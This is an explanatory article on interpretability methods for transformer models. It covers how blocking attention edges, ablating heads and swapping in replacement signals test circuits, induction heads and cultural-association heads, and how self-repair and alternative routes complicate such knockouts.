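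Single-layer knockouts are still useful for comparing layers. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) blocked attention from the answer position to one object's image tokens at a time, one layer at a time, in the 36-layer Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A typical question asked which piece of furniture is to the right of the white refrigerator. They linked failures on questions with several relational steps to direct attention in late layers, and failures to select the right object or read its attributes mainly to the feed-forward networks. They deliberately left indirect routes open, so their method measures what direct attention adds in each layer and will understate how much the model depends on the object overall.

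### When blocking attention improves the answer

If an edge carries misleading information, removing it should help. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding irrelevant images, or distractors, to questions about a single image. They rotated the answer options and counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every order. Five distractors lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 70.7% to 51.4%.

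The model could usually pick out the relevant image when asked, and naming that image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points lost to distractors on a more lenient measure of accuracy. This suggests that looking at the wrong image doesn't explain most of the errors. Huynh and colleagues therefore blocked different links from the distractors in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28 layers, numbered from 0. They tested each block on 2,323 questions that the model got right without distractors but wrong with them, and on 4,118 that it got right both times.

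| Blocked in layers 9 to 17 | Errors repaired | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| All other tokens reading the distractors | 56% | 5% |
| Text after the images reading the distractors | 47% | 5% |
| Last position reading the distractors | 3% | 2% |
| Every image reading anything before it | 10% | 57% |

Blocking attention from the text to the distractors repaired about 1,090 answers and broke about 200. Blocking it only from the last position had almost no effect, so the interference mostly reached the answer indirectly, through other text tokens, as video information did in multiple-choice questions. Applying the text block in all 28 layers repaired 57% of the errors, only ten percentage points more than applying it in the nine middle layers. Applying it only in early or only in late layers repaired far fewer errors on most benchmarks.

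The attention weights only partly predicted this. Question tokens directed about 10 to 15% of their attention to images, and this total changed little as distractors were added, but with five distractors, most of it went to the distractors. The last position gave images only about 5% of its attention on average. The links whose removal eliminated nearly half of these errors therefore carried a modest share of attention.

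The last row of the table is a less fair comparison than it looks. Earlier work proposed separating images from one another to reduce interference, but it trained the model with that mask. Here the mask was applied without such training, and it also stops every image, including the relevant one, from attending to the opening tokens of the prompt, which Huynh and colleagues identify as containing an attention sink. Losing the sink could explain many of the 57% of correct answers that became wrong. The result is good evidence that this mask harms a model that wasn't trained with it, but weaker evidence that interference between images is unimportant.

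In practice, blocking the distractors requires already knowing which images they are. Huynh and colleagues instead trained the model to give similar answers with and without distractors, which raised accuracy with five distractors from 51.4% to 67.0%. Ordinary training on the same examples reached 64.1%. Both kinds of training moved the question tokens' attention towards the relevant image, so this shift can't explain the additional gain from training for similar answers.

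An improvement after a knockout has other possible causes. In the video experiments, blocking attention from the last position to the wrong option raised the probability of the right one, probably because the question was easier without a competing option. Among questions the model had answered wrongly, blocking attention between frames lowered the probability of the wrong answer for some and raised it for others. Kim and colleagues suggest that misleading links between frames caused the errors in the first group, and that the model relied on static details of the scene in the second.

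π0.5's results on LIBERO-10 contain a stranger case. With the links between images and text blocked in the input, the robot never succeeded. When Shi and colleagues also stopped the action tokens from reading the text, success rose to 71.5%. A plausible explanation is that text vectors computed without the images were unlike those in training and misled the action tokens, so that removing them helped. If so, the first knockout did much of its damage by creating a bad signal rather than by withholding a good one. The other three sets of tasks showed no such recovery, so this explanation remains tentative.

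## Blocking attention inside single heads in circuit analysis

A circuit is a small set of model components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. In a well-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper proposes that 26 heads are mainly responsible, and that they detect the name that occurs twice and copy the other one. Since the proposal states which positions each head reads, an experimenter can test it by blocking attention from one position to another in a single head, rather than in every head of a layer.

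### What a circuit claims

The table gives the main groups of heads, with the edge that each group mostly uses in this sentence.

| Heads | Query position | Key position | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | "John" comes just before this position |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | Where the name occurred before |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | Where the name occurred before |
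| S-inhibition heads | last "to" | second "John" | Which name and position to avoid |
| Name-mover heads | last "to" | "Mary" | The name "Mary" |

("S" stands for the subject, John. Two further groups are heads that work against the right answer and backup heads that take over when the name movers fail.)

Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one averaged 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They call this test faithfulness, but the term is narrower here than for heatmaps because the test compares only the circuit's performance with the model's.

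A circuit can pass this test and still be a poor account of the model. When Wang and colleagues left out the backup heads, the opposing heads and a few others, the smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. So they also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still agreed. When they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, only the full circuit still matched the model. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the full circuit and the model, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit omits.

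If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, as the circuit implies, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John a third time instead lowered the figure to 0.4%. These results support the idea that the model relies on repetition, but they don't show which heads detect it.

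### From a whole head to one edge

The simplest way to test a head is to remove its output. Kadem and Zheng recount that Michel and colleagues did this with each of BERT's 144 heads and found that most contributed little. If removing a head hurts performance, the experimenter learns that the model depends on that head, but not which of its attention links matter.

This matters because one head can do several jobs. Induction heads are named for copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. In the Mary and John sentence, that word would be "went", which is not a useful answer. Wang and colleagues found that the heads' output instead gives later heads the position of the first "John". Removing an induction head would stop both jobs in every sentence.

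Wang and colleagues narrowed their knockouts by replacing a head's output at only one position. Blocking an attention edge narrows the test further, because the head at that position can still read the other tokens. They did not test the circuit this way, but their example sentence illustrates the procedure well.

The experimenter first finds candidate heads, for example by looking for heads that strongly affect the output or attend in the expected pattern. They then specify the edge each head is supposed to use. For a name mover, this is the edge from the last "to" to "Mary", which received 0.59 of the heads' attention on average. The experimenter blocks this edge in that head alone, reruns the model and measures the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

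Suppose that a name mover at the last "to" gives an attention weight of 0.6 to "Mary", 0.1 in total to the two mentions of "John", 0.1 to "store" and 0.2 to the other words. Suppose also that each unit of attention to a name adds 5 to that name's logit, and that attention to other words affects neither name's logit. The head then contributes $5(0.6 - 0.1) = 2.5$ to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

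| Intervention on the head | Attention to "Mary" | Attention to "John" | Contribution to logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| Edge to "Mary" blocked | 0 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| Edge to "Mary" zeroed, no rescaling | 0 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Edge to "store" blocked | 0.67 | 0.11 | 2.78 |
| Whole head set to zero | – | – | 0 |

Blocking the edge to "Mary" lowers the logit difference by 3.75, which is more than the 2.5 lost by removing the whole head. The blocked head starts to promote "John" when its remaining attention weights are rescaled.

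The edge to "store" is a control because the circuit doesn't need it. Blocking it slightly raises the logit difference in this example, as "Mary" gains some of the freed attention. But it is a weak control because it had only a sixth of the weight of the edge to "Mary". A control edge with a weight similar to that of the "Mary" edge would help separate the effect of losing that specific link from the effect of removing a lot of attention.

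The best controls come from the circuit itself. At the last "to", name movers should depend on attention to "Mary", and S-inhibition heads should depend on attention to the second "John". Blocking "Mary" in the S-inhibition heads, or the second "John" in the name movers, should do much less harm. If all four results came out this way, they would support the proposed division of labour. Blocking either link in every head at once could not do so, because it would not show which heads depend on that link.

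### What to put in place of a removed signal

An experimenter who removes a whole head has to decide what later layers receive instead of its output. Those layers may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset, which replacing the output with zeros would remove. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages.

An average over sentences keeps whatever those sentences have in common. Every task sentence repeats one name, so an average over them would still give later heads the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They averaged separately for each sentence template, so that the replacement kept the grammatical information for its position.

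A third option is to replace the head's output with its output on another input, either random or matched to the original. For the Mary and John sentence, a matched input has the same wording with other names. A matched input disturbs the model less, but someone has to design suitable pairs for each task, and some tasks may not have any.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), propose to search for the constant that does the least damage. If $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on input $x$, and $M_A(x, a)$ is its output when component $A$ always supplies the value $a$, they choose

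$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $L$ measures the difference between the outputs. They start from the average and improve it by gradient descent.

Their reason is that a replacement deletes information about the input and can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For instance, a head output taken from a sentence about Tom and Anna may cause later layers to suppress "Tom". A constant contains nothing about the input, so every constant deletes the same information. If one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage can't be due to deletion.

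Li and Janson compared the methods on the same task, applying each to one head or feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small at a time. The middle column gives the damage from the optimised constant as a percentage of the damage from each method, for the median component. The last column gives the agreement between each method's ranking of the components and the ranking from matched inputs, where 1 is perfect agreement.

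| Replacement | Damage from optimised constant, relative to this method | Rank correlation with matched inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average over the task | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average over matched inputs | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Value from a matched input | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimised constant | 100% | 0.907 |

A typical component thus looks about nine times as important with zeros as with the optimised constant. The choice of replacement also affects how good a circuit seems. With the optimised constant, the best circuit that Li and Janson found did only 29% less damage than the hand-built circuit of the same size. With the other methods they tested for circuits, even smaller circuits did 84 to 85% less damage than the hand-built one. (Their circuits consist of links from one component's output to another's input, which they call edges.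 These are not attention edges between two positions.)

The optimised constant does the least damage of any constant by definition, so low damage alone doesn't show that it is the right choice. Replacing a component with this constant measures how well the model could perform without that component. This can differ from how much the component contributes in an ordinary run, because the search may find a value that helps the rest of the model compensate for its absence.

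Blocking an edge removes the need to choose a replacement vector, but it can still cause spoofing. In the worked example, losing "Mary" accounts for 3.0 of the 3.75 drop. The other 0.75 comes from the extra attention to "John", which gives later layers a false signal.

### Swapping in a signal

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, sends a signal from another sentence along a chosen route without blocking any attention edges. It measures one head's direct effect on a later component, such as the query of a name mover.

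The experimenter runs the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and saves the output of every head in both runs. A third run uses the original sentence but replaces the sending head's output with the one saved from the other version. All other heads keep their saved outputs from the original sentence, so the change can't reach the receiving component through them, while the feed-forward layers recompute their outputs. The experimenter records the receiving component's input in this run. A final run on the original sentence inserts only that recorded input and computes everything after it normally.

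Wang and colleagues found the circuit by applying this method backwards from the output. Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the logits, and the three that helped most were the name movers. They then looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching the paths from all four heads to these queries shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". Knocking out the S-inhibition heads would have affected every later component that reads their output, so it could not have isolated their effect on the name movers' queries.

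Swapping signals can also show what a head's output contains. S-inhibition heads might reduce the name movers' attention to the name "John" or to the position where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' entire outputs with outputs from sentences that changed the name signal, the position signal, or both.

| Signal about the name | Signal about the position | Logit difference |
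|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 3.55 |
| Unrelated name | Correct | 2.45 |
| Correct | Reversed | −0.99 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

Position mattered more than the other signal. Reversing both signals made the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Blocking the edge from the last "to" to the second "John" in these heads could not separate the signals, because both travel along it.

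### Induction heads

When a word appears again, an induction head predicts the word that followed it earlier. After "vintage cars ... vintage", the head attends to "cars" and raises the probability that "cars" comes next. The same rule might help a model with in-context learning, which means learning a task from examples in its prompt.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence for this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), describing that work in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, write that the heads appeared early in training, at the same time as models became markedly better at learning from context, and that removing or changing the heads made models worse at it. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts later words in a text than earlier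 ones, which is only indirectly related to solving a task from examples.

Crosbie and Shutova tested accuracy on such tasks in Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. To find candidate heads, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens four times and measured how much each head attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token. They selected the top 1% and top 3% of heads by this measure.

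In one task, the model had to recognise letter sequences such as "X H X H" as repetitions. In another, it had to distinguish fruit-animal pairs from furniture-profession pairs. The labels were the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", so the model could learn them only from the examples. When the query paired "mango" with "shark", no example in the prompt contained "mango", so the model could not answer just by finding an exact match and copying what followed it.

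Crosbie and Shutova first replaced the selected heads' outputs with averages. In a separate test, they kept the heads and blocked only their induction pattern, so that a token could no longer attend to any token that directly followed an earlier token of the same kind. For example, a fruit word could not attend to the animals that followed earlier fruits, and the final colon could not attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. In the letter tasks, they applied this rule only to labels, line breaks and colons. The table gives percent accuracy for interventions on 3% of heads, with random heads drawn from the same layers as the induction heads.

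| Model and task | Nothing removed | Induction heads removed | Only induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letter repetition | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, letter repetition | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |
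| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 41.3 | 37.4 | 73.1 |

(The tasks with two labels had ten examples in the prompt and those with four had twenty.)

Removing induction heads did far more harm than removing random heads in every row. In Llama, blocking the pattern reproduced most of this harm. For word pairs with two labels, the drop was 17.2 points from blocking the pattern and 30.0 from removing the heads. The rest of the harm may come from losing other functions of these heads, although the two interventions also replace the lost signal differently.

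In InternLM2, blocking the pattern did more harm than removing the heads. Crosbie and Shutova take this to mean that the heads depend on their particular pattern. The worked example with "Mary" suggests another explanation. A blocked head still produces an output, but from the wrong tokens, which may disrupt the model's prediction more than an average output does.

Crosbie and Shutova removed random heads as a control, but they did not block an equal share of attention to other tokens in the induction heads, which would help to decide between these explanations. Without that comparison, the results strongly support a role for these heads in learning from examples, but support somewhat less strongly the claim that the model needs them for copying after a match. Crosbie and Shutova tested the pattern only on these artificial tasks. On ordinary language tasks, they removed whole heads, which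 generally reduced the benefit of examples more than removing random heads did. They note that a targeted knockout can't rule out contributions from other mechanisms.

### Control edges and random heads

*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) includes both kinds of control. Floro and Benedetto studied questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese presenter, an equally experienced Caucasian American presenter, or either one to speak about Feng Shui. The benchmark counts the Chinese presenter as correct. Floro and Benedetto examine only how the model links a custom to a group, and treat whether it should answer this way as a separate, normative question.

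They measured how far a model leans towards "either" by

$$S = \ln\frac{P(\text{either})}{P(\text{first person}) + P(\text{second person})}$$

and compared $S$ between two versions of each question. One version included the group associated with the custom and the other replaced it with an unrelated group. The average difference in $S$, ignoring its sign, is what they call binding strength. They used 847 such pairs, covering 66 customs and other cultural items.

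To find candidate heads, Floro and Benedetto trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions using the heads' attention between the groups and the item. They restricted it to few heads and kept those it selected in at least three of five rounds, which left two or three heads per model. In these heads, they then blocked the edges from the words for the associated group to the item, such as from "Chinese" to "Feng Shui". As a control, they blocked the same heads' edges from the other group in the question to the item.

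They also needed to know how much binding strength changes when they block edges in heads with no special role. For each of four instruction-tuned models, they randomly picked the same number of other heads from the same layers, blocked the edges from the associated group to the item, and repeated this 100 times. The results form a null distribution, the range of effects to expect if the selected heads were no different from others in their layers.

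| Model | Selected heads, associated group | Selected heads, other group | Random heads, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −23.5% | +5.8% | −0.2 ± 1.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −13.2% | +5.6% | +0.2 ± 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.4% | +5.9% | 0.0 ± 0.7% |
| Nemo-12B | −12.3% | +5.3% | −0.2 ± 0.8% |

None of the 400 random trials had as large an effect as the selected heads. With 100 trials per model, the chance of such a result under the null distribution is about 1% or less. The control edge is just as informative. It belongs to the same heads and leads to the same item, but blocking it slightly increased binding strength.

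The random heads are a weaker control than they appear. Most of them probably attend only weakly from the group's position to the item, so blocking that edge removes little attention. A comparison with random heads that attend about as strongly along this edge would show whether the selected heads matter because of their function or only because they attend more strongly.

Floro and Benedetto also acknowledge that they selected heads for telling the two versions apart and then tested them on the same distinction. They partly address this problem by blocking the same heads in versions of the models without instruction tuning, where binding strength fell by 9.0 to 17.4%. But those models had much weaker binding to begin with, and the questions were the same. Floro and Benedetto also regard the drops as lower bounds, partly because later layers can compensate for a blocked edge.

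The blocked edges in the selected heads seem to help the models recall which group is associated with an item, as well as act on that association. When the researchers asked the models directly which group is most associated with an item, blocking the same edges weakened the response to the associated group by 4.8 to 31.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, this effect was almost twice as large as the effect on binding strength (31.1% against 16.4%), while in Gemma-2-9B it was smaller (4.8% against 13.2%).

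Floro and Benedetto also varied the strength of the intervention. If $o$ is a head's normal output and $o_{\text{blocked}}$ is its output with the edges blocked, they inserted

$$o_\beta = o_{\text{blocked}} + \beta\,(o - o_{\text{blocked}})$$

where $\beta = 0$ is the full block, $\beta = 1$ is the normal model, and larger values exaggerate what the edges contribute. (They call this number $\alpha$.) With values of 2 and 3, the models chose the associated group 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points more often. Accuracy on questions without a cultural link fell by less than a point in three models and by up to 1.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B. A graded effect in both directions is better evidence than a block alone that the edges carry a usable signal, since general disruption would be unlikely to improve the answers.

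### Why a head attends where it does

A knockout doesn't show why a head attended to a position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes a way to find out.

They use features, directions in a model's internal vectors that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each vector from a few features at a time, supplies the list. Suppose that the vector at the query position is a sum of features $u_a$ with strengths $c_a$, and the vector at the key position is a sum of features $u_b$ with strengths $d_b$. A head's score is a dot product of linear transformations of these two vectors, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

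$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} c_a\, d_b\; u_a^\top W u_b$$

Here $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The full formula also has terms for constants and for what the features don't capture.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" combine two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. Suppose the first search adds 1.5 to the attention score of "Sally" and the second adds 2.5. A friend's name elsewhere in the text would get only the first 1.5, so "Sally" would receive $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as much attention. Without the second search, the two names would receive equal attention.

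To test this explanation, they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only when computing attention scores, in roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. The edge stayed open and the value vector was unchanged, but the model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. Blocking the edge might well have produced the same answer, but it could not have shown whether the heads selected "Sally" because it was a name, an aunt's name, or a word at a certain distance.

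A knockout on one prompt can also miss heads that matter on another. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found one set of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match and another set that does so when they don't. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the first set attended less, the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". On the yellow prompt, blocking attention from the colour to "banana" in the second set would probably not change the answer, because those heads hardly attend to "banana" there.

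The method explains an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the competing positions, and the researchers still have to look for important competitors by hand. They did not study how word position affects the "Sally" example. In the multiple-choice example, they could not trace how the model recognises the correct option because the features did not capture enough of the vectors involved. They label heads by their role in one prompt and generally expect the same heads to play other roles elsewhere.

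## Other routes and compensation when an edge is blocked

A token can be essential even if blocking an attention edge to it hardly changes the output, because its information may reach the output by another route or other heads may supply the missing signal. A small effect shows only that the model doesn't need this edge when the rest of the model is intact.

### Two routes that are each enough

Suppose a model completes "France has its capital in" with "Paris", and information about France can reach "in" by two routes. Route A is the direct edge from "in" to "France". Route B runs through "capital", which attended to "France" in an earlier layer.

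| Blocked | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Route A | 0.88 |
| Route B | 0.88 |
| Both routes | 0.20 |

When only one route is blocked, the probability stays at 0.88, so either route is nearly enough alone. The joint knockout shows that the model does need the information the two routes carry. An experimenter who ran only the single knockouts could wrongly conclude that "in" hardly uses information about France.

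Blocking route A therefore causes a drop of 0.02 if route B is open and 0.68 if route B is blocked. Averaging the two gives 0.35 for each route, which adds up to the full drop of 0.70. However, no experiment in the table produces a drop of 0.35.

Probabilities near 1 are hard to change, which can make independent routes look redundant. Using the log odds of "Paris" avoids this problem. They fall from 2.20 to 1.99 when either route is blocked. If the two effects added up, blocking both routes would lower the log odds to 1.79, a probability of 0.86. The actual probability is far lower, at 0.20, so the routes must be able to replace each other.

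The table doesn't show whether both routes carried the information in the normal run or route B contributed little until the experimenter blocked route A. To find out, the experimenter has to measure route B's contribution before and after the block.

### Relay tokens between the question and the answer

A relay token picks up information from one position and passes it on to another in a later layer. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) use relay tokens to explain a modest knockout effect in a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared prompts that put the question before the image with prompts that put it after. On the NaturalBench benchmark, the model answered all four items correctly in 27.0% of groups when the question came first and 35.1% when it came last.

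They then blocked the answer position from attending to the question, the image or, as a control, a random stretch of text. Each block covered all 36 layers. The table shows the change in accuracy on 250 yes/no items.

| Blocked for the answer position | Question first (normally 0.576) | Question last (normally 0.588) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text | +0.004 | −0.008 |

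Only the drops of 0.056 and 0.096 were statistically significant. When the question came last, blocking it lowered accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532, a net loss of 14 correct answers. One might expect a much larger loss, because a model can't answer a question it has no access to.

But the block stopped only the answer position from attending to the question. The tokens between the two, which are punctuation and the instruction to answer yes or no, could still attend to the question in early layers, and the answer position could then attend to those tokens. If so, the knockout measures what direct attention adds to the information that already arrives through the tokens in between.

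The drop is also large relative to the model's margin above chance. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, guessing would score 0.50, so the block removed nearly two thirds of that margin. The same model answered 79% of individual items correctly in the main NaturalBench experiment, so the size of the drop on these 250 items may not be typical.

Abhinandan and colleagues argue for the relay account from what is generally known about transformers and did not isolate the relay tokens. They did try a wider knockout that included those tokens. When the question came first, the loss from blocking the image rose from 0.096 to 0.204 with the wider knockout. They treat this only as supporting evidence because the wider knockout behaved less cleanly, and some of the extra loss may come from removing more attention.

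Relay tokens also complicate the paper's conclusion that the answer position gets information from the question only when the question comes last. When the question comes first, the image tokens come after it and can attend to it, and the paper's measurements show that the question changes their vectors. The answer position may therefore get information about the question through the image tokens, and blocking its direct attention to the question would not reveal this.

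### Intermediate results in a small reasoning model

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, give more detailed evidence about what intermediate positions hold. They trained a six-layer transformer with one head per layer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the links between nodes, then the goal and the root, and the model must write out the path from root to goal. It wrote the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

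The first layer copies each parent node to the position of its child. Each later layer can then move one step up the tree from the goal, so the last position can trace at most five steps. For longer paths, the model also uses positions that have nothing else to contribute, such as commas. The paper calls these register tokens. They come before the goal in the prompt, so they can't depend on it, and each traces a path upwards from some other node. If the last position has traced the goal back to node B, and a register token holds a path from B back to A, the last position can copy that path and continue from A.

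Brinkmann and colleagues blocked the last position's attention to the register tokens in the final two layers to find out which ones mattered for a given tree. For evidence of what the tokens held, they trained a linear classifier on the tokens' vectors after layer four. The classifier recovered the expected partial paths with an F1 score of 92.8%.

Brinkmann and colleagues also replaced these vectors with vectors from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four steps, almost none at five steps and a significant effect on longer ones. An experimenter who tested only short paths would have concluded that the register tokens do nothing. They analysed only prompts that list the links from the leaves upwards, and they say it is unclear whether large language models solve such tasks in the same way.

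### Self-repair after removing heads and layers

In both of these models, the information could travel along routes that were open before any intervention. In self-repair, later components change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. Researchers have mostly studied this by removing whole heads or layers. Blocking an edge also changes a head's output, so later components could respond in the same way.

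Wang and colleagues came across self-repair when they removed all three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small at once. These heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence about Mary and John, yet the logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched again, found other heads that now affected the output directly, and labelled the top eight backup name movers. Four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers before the removal. The other four had behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally.

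Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and could teach the rest to compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

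On 1,209 factual queries, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They compared the layer's direct effect (what it adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays fixed) with the total change after the rest of the model had adjusted. When the replaced layer was a middle layer, this adjustment restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit of the top answer and now lowered it less.

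The balance between the two shifted with depth. At layer 23 of 32, almost the whole response came from the feed-forward layers. The direct effect of the removed layer explained 92% of the variation in the response at that layer, but this figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it restored. On average, compensation was incomplete at every layer after the thirteenth.

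Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on general text and measured self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

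They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They also report informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, which fits the large losses that Crosbie and Shutova found when they removed induction heads.

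Part of the repair doesn't require any other component to respond. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

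If the correct token's logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.24 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.27. The 2% change in scale offsets almost half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though elsewhere they describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair. They advise against treating it as precise.

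### How common compensation is

Two 2026 papers suggest that much of what looks like a response to damage is already present in normal runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed how strongly one layer contributed, the next layer adjusted its correction. If a layer's output is removed, the next layer should therefore write less of the vector that opposes it.

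This kind of correction was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers found there. It was also strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, while Rushing and Nanda found self-repair mainly in later layers. And a vector that opposes the previous layer's output doesn't necessarily affect the logit of the answer.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of removing it. Their four models judged whether factual statements were true or false, and one or two neurons in each model carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to the value for the opposite verdict ($\lambda = -1$), and measured the contribution $E$ of components further along:

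$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

The contributions changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only after damage should stay flat and then jump. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning they supported the verdict more as the main signal weakened. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test on the Mary and John task also followed a line with a negative slope.

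Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these components always oppose the main signal, and that an ablation only removes what they were opposing. The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch, but a negative slope doesn't prove that a component normally works against the answer. If $b = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, the component adds 0.5 in the normal model and 1.0 when the main signal is gone, as a partly active backup would. The researchers also chose components whose weights linked them to words for true and false, so the 68 of 81 doesn't estimate how common compensation is.

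### What it costs to close the other routes

An experimenter who blocks a window of neighbouring layers, as Geva and colleagues did for factual recall, cannot tell which layer in the window carried the information. Blocking every layer closes the direct link completely but does not show when the information moves. Information can also still travel through relay tokens, as the experiment that blocked all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B illustrates.

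An experimenter can also block a relay in two ways. In the example with "France", they can stop "in" from reading "capital", but this also removes what "capital" itself contributes. Stopping "capital" from reading "France" is more selective, but it changes the vector at "capital" for every later position that reads it. The information may also take another path, such as through "its". To block every such path, the experimenter has to stop all later tokens from reading "France", which no longer tests a particular link.

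Joint knockouts can detect redundancy directly, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Testing only pairs can miss redundancy, because if three routes are each sufficient, blocking any two changes little. Wang and colleagues searched for damaging sets by adding one head at a time instead of testing every combination, but the resulting sets usually mixed heads with different roles and were hard to interpret.

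An approach that takes less computation is to remove the known heads first and then look for other heads that have become more important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on the same circuit by comparing the intact model with one that lacked the three name movers. The method ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for removing heads one at a time from the intact model and 50% for chance. But the experimenter has to know the main heads in advance, and the test used a circuit whose backups Wang and colleagues had already identified.

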